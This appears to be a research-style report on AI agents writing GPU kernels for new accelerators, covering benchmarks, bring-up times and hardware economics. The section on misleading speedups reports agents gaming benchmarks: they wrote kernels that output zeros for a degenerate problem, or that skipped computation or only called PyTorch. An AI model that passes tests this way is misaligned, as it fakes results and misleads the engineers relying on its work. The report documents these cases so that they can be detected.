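| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 → 59 | 60 → 40 | 55 → 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 → 46 | 46 → 16 | 39 → 2 |

Claude Opus 4.8 could still write correct code for the B200. Its attention backward kernels gave correct results in 92 percent of attempts, but most of them were generic CUDA that didn't use the chip's new features, which a test that checked only the results would not have detected.

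How long a chip has been in the training data explains at most part of the gap. Nvidia published the manual for Blackwell's instructions in January 2025, the month Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data ends. Gemini still wrote a matrix kernel for the B200 that ran at 89 percent of cuBLAS's speed. Opus 4.8, with a cutoff a year later, reached 101 percent. Both models did worse on attention kernels, which require more coordination between parts of the chip.

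The guide made a large difference in a test with Gemini. When Zhang and colleagues supplied only the chip's specifications, about a quarter of the attempts gave correct results, and none used the specialized instructions. With code templates for those instructions, 20 percent of the attempts were correct, and all of the correct ones used the instructions. Adding rules for data layout and synchronization raised the share of correct attempts to 39 percent. This suggests that a model with a good guide can use instructions it would not choose on its own.

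Gemini also did better on the B200 when it could write in Triton. Its best Triton kernel for the attention backward pass ran at 51 percent of the speed of Nvidia's cuDNN, compared with 20 percent for its best low-level version. Triton's compiler produces slower code than experts write for Blackwell, but Triton is the better choice for a model that can't yet handle the chip's details.

*KernelShift* (Huang, Du et al., 2026) studied the same problem on Arm processors. These are CPUs rather than accelerators, but their hardware changes are easy to compare with those in GPUs. Arm's Neon, SVE and SVE2 extensions all operate on rows of numbers. SME2 adds storage for whole matrix tiles and instructions that multiply into them, much as tensor cores do. Agents had 40 tool calls per kernel to compile, test or inspect their code.

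The agents did about as well on SVE2 as on SVE. Every model's speed relative to the expert kernels for each extension changed by at most about 6 percent. SME2 was much harder. On six kernels, the relative speed of three of the five models fell by more than half. GLM-5.3, the best of the five on SVE, fell from 46 to 21 percent of expert speed. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 44 to 56 percent, though its results varied widely between runs.

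The difference between the models came mainly from how often they used the new matrix tiles. Opus used them in 15 of its 18 final kernels, GLM-5.3 in 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1. On one 16-bit matrix multiplication, Opus switched to the tiles and reached 94 percent of the expert kernel's speed, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept using the older method and reached 5 percent.

New instructions can make an agent's kernels slower. On an Apple M4, GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, reached 14 percent of expert speed when it could use only Neon, but 8.5 percent with all of SME2 available. It often abandoned its working Neon approach, failed to get the new code right and settled for something slower. In a separate test, Arm's documentation raised its speed from 8 to 13 percent, but also shifted it toward Neon, which it used for 14 of its 20 best kernels, up from 7. A list of common mistakes with SME2 helped more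 and doubled the average speed, although 5 of the 20 kernels got worse.

If accelerators follow the same pattern, agents should find the step from the B200 to Rubin easier than the step from Hopper to Blackwell, because Rubin keeps TCGEN05 and tensor memory. Stronger models may also handle large steps better. GPT-6 Astra used both features on the B200 when Costa and colleagues substituted it for Triton's compiler, but Blackwell was no longer new by then. None of these tests used Rubin or the MI455X, the chips with hardly any published code in 2026.

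### Why headline speedups mislead

The baseline is usually the main reason for a very large speedup. Kundu and colleagues also ran KernelArc on B200 tasks from SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark from Nvidia, and held first place on its public ranking for each task they entered in August 2026. Their speedups on four of the tasks look very different depending on the comparison:

| Task on the B200 | Speedup over PyTorch | Speedup over the optimized baseline |
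|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication after attention | 1.40 | 1.06 |
| Backward pass of a mixture-of-experts layer | 291 | 1.13 |
| Attention with 4-bit numbers | 1,327 | 44 |
| Attention with text stored in pages | 61,973 | 144 |

The PyTorch program for the second task runs 256 expert networks one after another, which left a lot of room for improvement. PyTorch references like this define the correct output, and nobody would use them to serve customers. Even the last column needs some care, because a speedup of 144 over an "optimized" baseline suggests that the baseline was not optimized very far.

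*KForge* (Sereda, Bartan and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent system, using Claude Opus 4.6, on two chips with very different amounts of existing software. On the B200, the system optimized three kernels that the language model gpt-oss-20b uses in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for serving models. At the batch size used to test the whole model, two of the new kernels were 13 and 8 percent faster and the third was 1 percent slower. The whole model's output rose 2.1 percent, from 2,602 to 2,657 tokens per second. The system could not work on Nvidia's attention kernel or some of its matrix kernels, because Nvidia doesn't publish their source code.

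On an Intel Arc B580, the same system made 37 KernelBench programs 5.13 times as fast on average, after five rounds each. The baseline was the better of PyTorch's two standard modes, because few hand-tuned kernels exist for that chip. The speedup came partly from merging operations and partly from multiplying in 16-bit numbers where the original programs specify 32-bit ones. The gap between 2 percent and a factor of five mostly reflects how much work people had already put into each chip's software, though the Intel result may well be more useful to someone who owns that chip.

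Across 79 kernels, Huang and colleagues found that agents gained less where the expert kernel was better. One normalization kernel in the popular program llama.cpp was only 1.3 times as fast as simple code, and agents typically beat it by a factor of six. Llama.cpp's expert kernels for certain compressed matrix multiplications were 25 to 29 times as fast as simple code, and agents reached only 57 to 69 percent of that speed.

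Average speedups can also be misleading. *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports an average speedup of 22x on an A100 across a set of KernelBench problems, but the geometric mean is only 2.7x. A few enormous speedups can produce this gap. For example, if 99 kernels run at the same speed as before and one becomes 2,000 times as fast, the ordinary average is 21x and the geometric mean is 1.08x.

A result for one matrix size may not carry over to others, and KernelArc's record on the H100 was for a single size. The first task in the table above covers 16 sizes, and a single agent got stuck below Nvidia's baseline. Several agents with shared notes beat the baseline on 14 of them. Their final solution uses Nvidia's own library and adds no new matrix kernel. It selects suitable library settings for each size and has the library add a second input during the multiplication, which saves a separate step.

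Some kernels are fast because they skip the computation. One KernelBench problem multiplies two matrices, takes the largest value in each row and then subtracts the average of what is left. Only one value per row is left, so the average equals that value and the result is always zero. Agents therefore wrote kernels that just output zeros. Hari and colleagues dropped the problem from their tests, but they found less obvious cases in other problems. If they had not filtered out such kernels and ones that only called PyTorch, their reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times as high.

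A computed speed limit helps to catch these cases. Hari and colleagues flagged any kernel that ran more than 10 percent faster than its limit, since it had probably left something out. SOL-ExecBench builds the limit into its score:

score = (t_base − t_limit) / (t + t_base − 2 × t_limit)

Here t is the kernel's running time, t_base is the baseline's, and t_limit is the shortest possible time. A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one at the limit scores 1. A very slow baseline can make a kernel's speedup arbitrarily large, but it can't raise this score above 1.

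The speed limit used in scoring assumes a certain amount of arithmetic, and a better algorithm may need less. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *D2K-Bench* with Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The direct version makes five passes over a large rectangular matrix, with two big multiplications in each. An expert version does most of the computation on smaller square matrices and needs only four big multiplications instead of ten. Some agents' kernels ran faster than the limit for the direct version, which pushed their scores above 1 or below zero, so Li and colleagues didn't use the score. Someone has to read the code to tell whether a kernel that beats its limit is a cheat or a real discovery.

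### Kernels from real servers

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, built a benchmark from kernels that ran on Alibaba's servers, whereas most benchmarks use problems that researchers chose. They recorded which kernels ran on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators and selected 30 operations in 440 sizes. The score is the percentage of the hardware limit that a kernel reaches, with each operation weighted by its share of the computing time. Attention makes up 36 percent of the weight.

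Researchers tested six models on an unnamed non-Nvidia accelerator. The models had to write in FlyDSL, a kernel language that barely appears in their training data. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 5.9 percent, even though 92 percent of its kernels gave correct results.

These scores are in one respect better than they look, because Alibaba's production kernels don't reach the limit either. In one case, its attention kernel ran at about 36 percent of the limit. On the median operation, Opus 4.7 almost exactly matched the production kernel's speed, and GPT-5.5 reached 85 percent of it. Both did much worse on the operations that take up most of the servers' time. Opus typically reached 21 percent of the limit on operations limited by memory bandwidth, but only 0.9 percent on those limited by arithmetic. The arithmetic-limited operations depend on careful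 tiling and overlap, the part of a kernel that changes most from chip to chip.

Many correct answers contained little new kernel code. Qwen3.7-Max gave correct results for 85 percent of the cases, but its programs spent only 44 percent of their running time in FlyDSL and most of the rest in PyTorch or existing libraries. Reusing that code may be sensible for a programmer short on time, but on a new chip someone has to write the library kernels first.

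A kernel that runs faster in isolation can also slow down the program that uses it. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels with strong benchmark scores routinely run slower than the originals when used in vLLM and SGLang. Those programs require certain data layouts, compile parts of the model together and send a changing mix of requests, and most benchmarks leave out these conditions.

### With and without expert designs

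Li and colleagues tried to separate agents' skill at finding a good design from their skill at turning it into fast code. They chose 26 tasks, including attention, mixture-of-experts layers and Muon, that had strong expert kernels for the B200. Each agent did every task twice, with up to 350 rounds of tool use each time. In one run, it received a written explanation of the expert's design, which covered the algorithm, data flow and low-level techniques but not the expert's code or tile sizes. The agents had to write in Triton.

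| Model | Without the design, percent of expert speed | With the design, percent of expert speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 115 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59 | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56 | 86 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51 | 58 |
| Kimi K3 | 50 | 59 |

The last two models failed some tasks, which lowers their averages. These figures are relative to expert code. Even Claude Fable 5's first correct kernel was about 18 times as fast as the PyTorch references.

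GPT-6 Astra beat the experts without being given their designs, which the other four models could not have done. It is less certain that it found equally good designs by itself, because the expert kernels come from public projects such as vLLM and FlashAttention, and the model may have memorized some of their ideas. The agents also had advance access to the matrix sizes Li and colleagues would test, whereas a library kernel has to work for many other sizes.

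The designs helped every model, but the most useful part differed between models. GPT-6 Astra gained most from the explanation of the algorithm and needed less help with the rest. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained more from the low-level techniques than from the description of the data flow. They still benefited from instructions on keeping the chip busy after reading how an expert had reduced the work.

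Other comparisons from 2026 also favored agents with human help. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes entries to a B200 kernel contest. People supplied reference kernels and helped interpret the profiles, and the resulting kernels were 1.12 to 29.68 times as fast as the contest's baseline. Agents working alone produced slower kernels in the final tests. The largest gains came from restructuring kernels to suit Blackwell rather than adjusting their settings.

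Yang and colleagues gave their agents a library of reference kernels, notes on optimization, and a stricter loop of profiling and revision. They tested this on three operations, each at one size and with a single timed run. With this help, Claude Opus 4.7's kernels went from 4 to 78 percent of the production kernels' speed to 117 to 131 percent. The largest improvement was on an operation for which the library already contained a FlyDSL kernel, which the agent adapted instead of writing its own.

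Broader tests also suggest that agents need less help than they used to. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested on its optimization tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). This is consistent with GPT-6 Astra's result, although METR's tasks concern optimization in general rather than new chips.

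The best agents can now write, test and tune a fast kernel unaided when the chip works in a familiar way. When a chip has new instructions, most agents still need people to supply a guide to them and a plan for organizing the work around them. In all of these experiments, someone had already worked out such a plan for the chip, but in the first months after a launch, people may still be looking for one.

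## How long does a new chip take to reach full efficiency, and has AI shortened the wait?

A model can run slowly on a new chip even when fast kernels for that chip exist. The software that trains or serves the model also has to call those kernels, divide the work among many chips and produce correct results. The time until a kernel like FlashAttention is released is therefore only part of the wait, and measuring the rest requires running complete models on the chip.

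### Measuring the wait

The catch-up lag is the time from a chip's first availability until its software reaches the efficiency at which it later settles. Let s(t) be the speed of a fixed task t months after the chip became available, and S the speed at which it eventually levels off. Then

lag = the first t at which s(t) ≥ 0.9 × S

The 90 percent threshold is a choice, and a stricter one gives a longer lag because software tends to approach its final speed gradually. The chip's peak speed is fixed, so if the amount of arithmetic stays the same, s(t)/S is also the ratio of utilization at time t to final utilization. The weakness of this measure is that nobody knows S until much later. For example, the A100 had been shipping for more than three years when FlashAttention-2 doubled the speed of attention on it.

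To measure how much software speeds up a chip over time, a benchmark can rerun the same model on the same chips after every software update. Any change in speed then comes from software, whereas comparing an old chip with a new one mixes the effects of hardware and software. SemiAnalysis runs such a benchmark, called InferenceX, for programs that serve language models. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that InferenceX runs continuously on more than 1,000 chips, from Nvidia's H200 to AMD's MI355X. The benchmark mostly uses the standard packages and published settings of vLLM and SGLang, so its results resemble what a customer would get. It also checks the accuracy of the model's answers at every point it measures.

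InferenceX reports two speeds. Throughput per GPU measures the tokens the system reads and writes per second, and speed per user measures the tokens each user receives per second. Serving more users at once raises throughput per GPU but lowers speed per user. Each chip therefore has a curve instead of a single score, and the speedup from a software update can vary widely depending on where on the curve it is measured.

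The benchmark also influences the software it measures. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) report in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that AMD's optimization agents take their performance targets from InferenceX. Most of the improvements should help real users too, but some may improve performance more at the benchmark's text lengths than on ordinary traffic.

### Kimi K2.5 on the MI355X

The fastest rise on record in this series came in March 2026. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* gives its speed in 4-bit format on 1 March and again on 26 March, for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000:

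| Requests at once | GPUs sharing the model | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per GPU | Throughput gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 6.6 → 78.9 | 29 → 337 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 8 | 6.1 → 50.5 | 105 → 870 | 8.3 |
| 64 | 8 | 5.0 → 23.3 | 349 → 1,647 | 4.7 |
| 64 | 8 → 4 | 5.0 → 19.0 | 349 → 2,687 | 7.7 |

The headline gain of 7.7x compares the best throughput on each date, but the number of GPUs sharing one copy of the model changed between those dates. With eight GPUs on both dates, the gain at 64 requests was 4.7x. SemiAnalysis also advertises gains of "up to 15x", which compare speed per user at equal throughput per GPU.

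The main cause was a fast kernel that vLLM hadn't been calling. Kimi K2.5 uses a form of attention that stores keys and values in compressed form, and AMD's kernel library AITER already had a hand-written kernel for it on the MI355X. That kernel is written for 16 attention heads per GPU. When eight GPUs share Kimi K2.5, each gets only 8 heads, so vLLM fell back on a much slower general-purpose Triton kernel. On 6 March, the vLLM project accepted a fix that repeats the 8 heads to fill all 16 places. The repetition adds some redundant work, but the AITER kernel is still far faster than the Triton one.

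This fix can't explain the whole gain. The highest throughput on 26 March came from sharing the model among four GPUs, which gives each GPU 16 heads, a number AMD's kernel accepted before the fix. By then SemiAnalysis had updated its settings to turn on AITER, distribute the experts among the GPUs and use a newer version of vLLM. AMD had also been tuning its 4-bit matrix kernels for the sizes of Kimi's experts. SemiAnalysis doesn't measure the effect of each change separately.

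Most of the 25 days went to getting the improvements to users. Programmers merged the fix five days after the first measurement, but its full effect didn't appear in the benchmark until almost three weeks later. AMD's attention kernel was finished even earlier.

The chip was still some way from its limit afterwards. Its best throughput was 67 percent of the B200's, despite the same memory bandwidth and similar peak speeds. Racks of 72 linked Nvidia GPUs were about five times as fast per GPU, due partly to software but also in large part to the links between the GPUs.

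Neither chip comes close to its peak arithmetic speed in this test. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 64 billion operations, not counting attention. At 2,687 tokens per second, the MI355X does about 172 trillion operations per second, less than 2 percent of its 4-bit peak. The speed of generating text for 64 users depends mostly on memory bandwidth and communication, so "full efficiency" for this task has to mean the best speed that anyone achieves on the chip.

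### New chips and new models

AMD launched the MI355X in June 2025, according to Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) in *AMD Advancing AI*, so the chip was about nine months old by March 2026. Kimi K2.5 started slowly on it because the model was new, and this kind of lag is measured from the model's release. Shortening the lag mostly involves choosing among existing kernels, adding support for unusual layers and finding good settings, with little rewriting of kernels for new matrix instructions.

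MiniMax-M3, a model released in June 2026, shows how quickly this can go when both chip makers make an effort. AMD supported it in 4-bit format within days, and on 18 June the MI355X was ahead of Nvidia's B200 and B300 on InferenceX. Nvidia caught up quickly. By 26 June, AMD had added three improvements:

- speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large one checks them together
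- an attention kernel in assembly code, the human-readable form of machine code
- 4-bit numbers for some of the traffic between GPUs

On 8 July, it extended its range again by converting more layers to 8-bit numbers and switching to another attention kernel. AMD itself said the contest was too close to name a clear winner.

AMD's charts mostly compare its 4-bit results with Nvidia's 8-bit results, so they are a poor test of the software. The smaller format alone can make a chip up to twice as fast. In the 26 June comparison, the MI355X had about three times the B200's throughput at the highest speeds per user (340 to 370 tokens per second), 44 percent more at 135 tokens per second and only about 10 percent more at 17. The lead at the highest speeds is too large for the format alone to explain, but Nvidia might well have been ahead at the lower speeds if both had used the same format. The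 dates are more informative than the ranking, because both companies made large improvements within a month of the model's release.

MLPerf, an older industry benchmark, has a longer record for Nvidia's chips. Companies tune their own entries, so the results are closer to what experts can achieve than to what ordinary users get. They usually submit results for running trained models twice a year. In April 2023, Nvidia reported that the H100's performance had risen by up to 54 percent since its first MLPerf entry the previous September. In March 2024, it reported that GPT-J, a small language model, ran almost three times as fast on Hopper chips as it had six months earlier. A training task modeled on GPT-3 ran 27 percent faster on 512 H100s in June 2024 than a year before.

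The largest of these gains came when the H100 had been on the market for well over a year. GPT-J was new to the benchmark in September 2023, and Nvidia was building TensorRT-LLM, its software for serving language models, around then. The H100's software had had time to mature for older tasks, but a new kind of task reopened the gap. A chip can go through several such lags during its life.

AI agents already help set up and start tests of new models. Shan and her colleagues at SemiAnalysis tell an agent to find the published settings for a model, add them to InferenceX and start the tests on each type of chip. If the serving software crashes, the agent looks for the cause and often writes a fix, with some guidance. They say a team of 2.5 engineers couldn't have kept up this pace three to six months earlier.

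The MI455X is a clearer example of a new chip, and in July 2026 its public software was far from ready. PyTorch accepted code to support it that month, but the code depended on an unreleased version of ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. SGLang built a package for the chip every night but didn't test the package on the chip. AMD had hoped to have nightly tests of vLLM and SGLang running by its conference that month, but later moved the target for the tests to October. At the conference, AMD said it would start shipping the chip at the end of the third quarter.

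Large customers start using new chips before the public does. *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (Fierce Network, 2026) reports that by late July OpenAI had been running GPT-class models on racks of MI455X chips for three months and expected to deploy them at "massive scale" toward the end of the year. On that schedule, large-scale use would begin about eight months after the first runs. The delay reflects both software work and AMD's trouble building the racks fast enough.

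### Anthropic's three days

Anthropic says it used its own AI model, Claude, to bring up AMD hardware. In *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), a recording of AMD's conference on 23 July 2026, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, says the company had expected moving to AMD hardware to be a big effort. AMD lent it a rack of MI355X GPUs to evaluate. According to Brown, one engineer connected the machine to Claude, asked it to bring the system up, and left it running over the weekend. Brown described the resulting graph of the performance of Anthropic's leading model as "just going up and up and up". Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, added that her team had offered help and Anthropic had said it didn't need any.

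Anthropic gave more detail in November, in a presentation to investors before its planned stock market listing. Brown said that Claude was running on AMD chips in three days "with basically no human intervention". Claude Mythos Preview wrote or ported nearly all of the kernels. Such a project previously took up to 12 months, according to *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Downing, 2026). The weekend and the three days are probably the same episode, though Anthropic doesn't seem to have said so.

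The three days cover much less than a complete move to AMD. International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026) says they refer to prompt processing for one model, at a useful level of performance. In prompt processing, a model reads its input before it starts to answer. It handles thousands of tokens at once, so most of the work is large matrix multiplications, for which AMD's libraries already had good kernels. Generating the answer is a separate job with different limits, and training needs additional kernels for the backward pass.

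Anthropic hasn't published the performance at the start or end of the three days, so the rising graph could end at 20 percent of what the chip can do or at 90. It also isn't clear what the 12 months cover. If they include all the work of moving Claude's services to a new kind of chip, with tests and large-scale deployment, then the 12 months and the three days are times for different jobs. A fair comparison would need the earlier time for prompt processing alone, the number of engineers, and the speed they reached.

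The circumstances were also favorable. The MI355X had been out for about a year, and most of its kernels and its compiler are open source, so Mythos had plenty of working code to learn from. Anthropic was already running Claude on several other kinds of accelerator, which usually forces a company to separate chip-specific code from the rest. Brown also had reason to present the work favorably on both occasions, because AMD had just agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and in November the audience was investors.

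Even so, this evidence is important because an agent had to get a whole stage of a very large model working on a different maker's chip, whereas most of the agent tests on single kernels started with a defined task and a reference program. Anthropic then committed to using up to two gigawatts of AMD's hardware. It would have been very unlikely to do that after a bad evaluation, although price and the shortage of chips surely mattered too.

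### Two weeks with portable software

A year earlier, a small team at Modular, which sells software for running models on many kinds of chip, had brought up the same chip in about two weeks, apparently without AI agents. According to *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355* (2025), by Sharpe, Singh and colleagues, the team had to prepare a demonstration for 16 September 2025 and first got access to an MI355X on 1 September. They installed their usual software, and it ran a model that same day.

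It ran because Modular's programming language and serving software leave the details of each chip to a few kernels. The team had also examined the machine code that its compiler produced for the MI355X before it had one to test. The remaining task was speed, and measurements pointed to matrix multiplication. The kernel for it has about 500 lines, with tile sizes and similar choices as parameters. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, the results on the first day of tuning were:

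| Matrix kernel | Speed, TFLOPS |
|---|---|
| Modular's, unchanged | 1,202 |
| AMD's hipBLASLt library | 1,561 |
| Modular's, after tuning | 1,611 |

The kernel went from 48 to 64 percent of the chip's peak in a day, assuming these were 16-bit multiplications, which the speeds suggest. Extending the result to the matrix sizes in real models took most of the first week, and work on attention followed in the second. Two engineers did the work, one of them on vacation for part of it, and by the end Modular's software was up to 2.2 times as fast as AMD's own version of vLLM.

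The hardware made this bring-up easier than most. Modular already supported the MI300X, and the MI355X kept the same family of matrix instructions while mainly adding larger matrix tiles, more shared memory and some faster ways to load and convert data. The move to the MI455X, with new instructions and smaller groups of threads, would be a harder test. Modular's account is also a company's report of its own success, and it includes little about workloads where the gain was smaller than 2.2x.

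Modular and Anthropic both got a model running on the MI355X within days, so a quick first run doesn't by itself show what AI has changed. Modular had spent several years on portable software before the two weeks began. Mythos seems to have let Anthropic get similar speed without preparing for AMD's chips in advance. That would matter more, because most companies haven't made such preparations.

### What Meta had to change besides kernels

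*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Meta and AMD, gives the fullest account of the later stages. Meta uses tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X GPUs to train the recommendation models that select which posts and ads to show. The MI350X is an air-cooled version of the MI355X with a lower power limit. The paper describes how the team got from a direct port of Nvidia code to the same training speed as on the B200.

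AMD's tools can translate most CUDA code automatically, and Meta used AI agents to repair what didn't compile. The translated code gave correct results but often ran slowly. A common cause was atomic operations, which let many threads add to the same number in memory without overwriting each other. AMD's MI350X has eight compute dies that must coordinate every such addition, and kernels that rely heavily on atomic operations could run more than ten times slower than on Nvidia's B200.

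Meta's engineers wrote down their solutions as instructions that an agent can apply to other kernels. In one attention kernel, the agent detected the problem with atomic operations and rewrote the code so that each group of threads first collects its sums in registers. The kernel's running time fell from 32 to 14 milliseconds, and the whole model trained 25 percent faster. Meta tried the agents on dozens of kernels. They succeeded on more than 80 percent of them and cut development time by about a factor of ten.

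Many of the gains had nothing to do with individual kernels. The MI350X has 288 GB of memory and the B200 has 180 GB, so settings that made sense for the B200 left much of the AMD chip's memory unused. The main changes were:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger batches of training examples | 26 percent faster at twice the batch size, 51 percent at six times, for one model |
| Storing intermediate results instead of recomputing them | 96 examples per second on one test model, against 72 on a B200 that had to recompute |
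| Moving lookup tables from the server's memory to the GPU's | more than 10 percent faster for one model |
| Reworking the library for communication between GPUs | from half the speed of Nvidia's library to within 10–15 percent |
| Allowing short bursts above the chip's power limit | 3 to 6 percent faster training |

The communication library had the same kind of mismatch that slows down kernels. It sent small messages in 128-byte pieces, but AMD's cache handles 64 bytes at a time, so it split every piece in two. Zhang and colleagues designed a format that fits 56 bytes of data and an 8-byte marker into one 64-byte unit. This doubled the speed of two common types of exchange.

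For one model that ranks posts, changes to batch size, recomputation and lookup tables made training 1.26 times as fast. Better kernels raised the total speedup to 1.5 times, so they contributed a factor of about 1.19. An agent that wrote perfect kernels but changed nothing else would have missed more than half of the improvement. Someone also had to check that each model still learned well with a different batch size.

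Across ten production models with the same batch sizes and numbers of GPUs, AMD's MI350X reached a geometric mean of 101 percent of the B200's throughput, with individual models ranging from 82 to 130 percent. Meta runs its B200s at 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000, and its MI350Xs at the full 1,000, so a B200 in another data center might do better. Matrix multiplications still took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X, partly because it lacks a number format called TF32 and has to emulate it with three 16-bit multiplications. The rest of the gap comes from less mature software for irregular matrix sizes.

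Meta published this result 16 months after AMD launched the chip. Meta doesn't say when the project began or when it reached equal speed, so the wait for this task was at most 16 months. By July 2026, 13 months after the launch, the company was using these GPUs in production for ranking and recommendation.

### Which parts of the wait have become shorter

The time to a first run has shrunk the most. It now takes hours or days on a chip that resembles its predecessor, given a portable software stack or a capable agent. There is less evidence for chips with new matrix instructions, since nobody has published a comparable bring-up on Rubin or the MI455X.

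Chips also reach useful speed sooner. Modular needed about two weeks, Anthropic's agent needed three days for one stage of one model, and Meta's agents cut the development time for a typical kernel by a factor of ten. But Kimi K2.5 was still almost unusable on the MI355X nine months after the chip's launch, even though AMD's library had a fast kernel. Someone has to notice such a problem before it can be fixed, and a public benchmark may have helped AMD's customers here as much as any code-writing tool.

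The evidence that full efficiency arrives sooner is much weaker. The MI355X trailed the B200 by a third on Kimi K2.5 after nine months, and Meta still had slow matrix multiplications after 16 months. The first release of FlashAttention came faster for Blackwell than for Hopper, but users then waited many more months for a mature version. The final efficiency gains also depend on many small decisions about batch sizes, memory and communication, which are harder to test than a single kernel.

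OpenAI's figures suggest that agents are still unreliable at some of this work. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those in writing code that serves models. These tasks weren't specifically about new chips, but the results are a reason not to generalize too much from Anthropic's story, because one successful weekend is compatible with a high failure rate. An agent that can measure its progress and try again for three days also has an advantage over one with a single assignment.

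Reliability at scale seems to have changed least. Large services now often process prompts on one group of servers, generate answers on another, and spread a model's experts across dozens of GPUs. Open software for Nvidia's chips had offered this combination since early 2024, but AMD published its first recipe for it in January 2026. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's techniques often worked alone but failed when combined. Until March, turning on one common option when running DeepSeek-R1 across several MI355X servers cut its score on a school mathematics test from more than 95 percent to close to zero.

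Some of these faults are hard to notice. A 4-bit kernel in AMD's library added its results to memory it hadn't cleared, so the model wrote fluent text with wrong answers. AMD fixed that in June. Another fault remained in July. Accuracy dropped from about 94 to 80 percent when the system handled exactly 64 requests at once. AMD traced it to rounding in rare cases and didn't prioritize a fix.

Agents can write fixes for such faults, but they need chips to test them on, and chips are scarce in the first months of a new generation. An AMD engineer working on multi-server software used to need a couple of servers. Now each engineer may run dozens of agents, each of which needs its own GPUs. Shan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's developers have more than ten times as much stable test capacity as AMD's. In July, AMD's managers moved machines away from the team building its vLLM tests, and the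 gap between those tests and the ones for Nvidia's chips, which had been narrowing, began to widen.

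## What keeps its value after a new chip arrives?

Work done for an old chip keeps some of its value after a new one arrives. Old chips stay in service for years and keep running the kernels that engineers tuned for them. A team that moves to the new chip can also reuse ideas, tests and notes from the old one, though it has to find out which of them still apply.

### Old kernels on old chips

Large cloud companies now expect to use their servers for five or six years, up from three or four, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). The figures come from company accounts and determine how quickly each company writes off what it paid. In early 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI, while Meta raised its figure to five and a half years for most of its servers.

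Critics consider these lives too long. Fortune (2026) reports one estimate that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, because it no longer earns enough to cover its purchase price, running costs and the cost of capital. But the owner of a three-year-old chip has already paid for it. The chip is worth running as long as it earns more than its power and upkeep cost, and its kernels stay useful for as long as it runs.

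Chips often run for longer than either side assumes. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google Cloud rented out Nvidia's P100 until September 2026 and that Microsoft's Azure kept the V100 until it was eight years old. Both companies retired the chips for reasons other than hardware failure. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Software support can end sooner. Nvidia dropped the V100 from CUDA 13.0 in August 2025, so anyone who still writes kernels for that chip needs an older version.

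New chips make up most of the world's computing power within a few years because companies buy so many more of them. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, not counting China, according to a company statement cited in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Each Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) projected that Hopper would provide only slightly more than a third of the two generations' combined computing power by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 20 million H100s by May 2026. The 4 million Hoppers would be about a fifth of that.

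To see what a faster kernel is worth on old hardware, suppose a company has 10,000 H100s and retires them evenly over five years. On the first day, an engineer finds a way to run their whole workload 10 percent faster:

| Year | Average number of chips in service | Extra output, in chip-years | Boost to the company's total computing power at the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 900 | 10% |
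| 2 | 7,000 | 700 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 5,000 | 500 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 3,000 | 300 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.07% |

The extra output is 2,500 chip-years, as much as the original fleet produces in three months. At the September 2026 H100 rent of $3.28 an hour, reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), the speedup would be worth about $72 million. That figure is rough because rents change a lot. The H100's rent had just risen 22 percent in a month as new chips were scarce, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

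An engineer who finds the same speedup a year later gets 64 percent of the benefit, and one who finds it after three years gets 16 percent. If the 10 percent speedup applies only to kernels that take 60 percent of the running time, the total benefit falls to about 1,440 chip-years.

The last column assumes that the company's total computing power, on old and new chips together, grows 2.3-fold each year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for all Nvidia chips since 2019. After two years the speedup still helps 6,000 chips, but it adds only about 1 percent to what the company can compute. A kernel for an old chip can therefore keep saving money long after it stops adding much to the company's total capacity.

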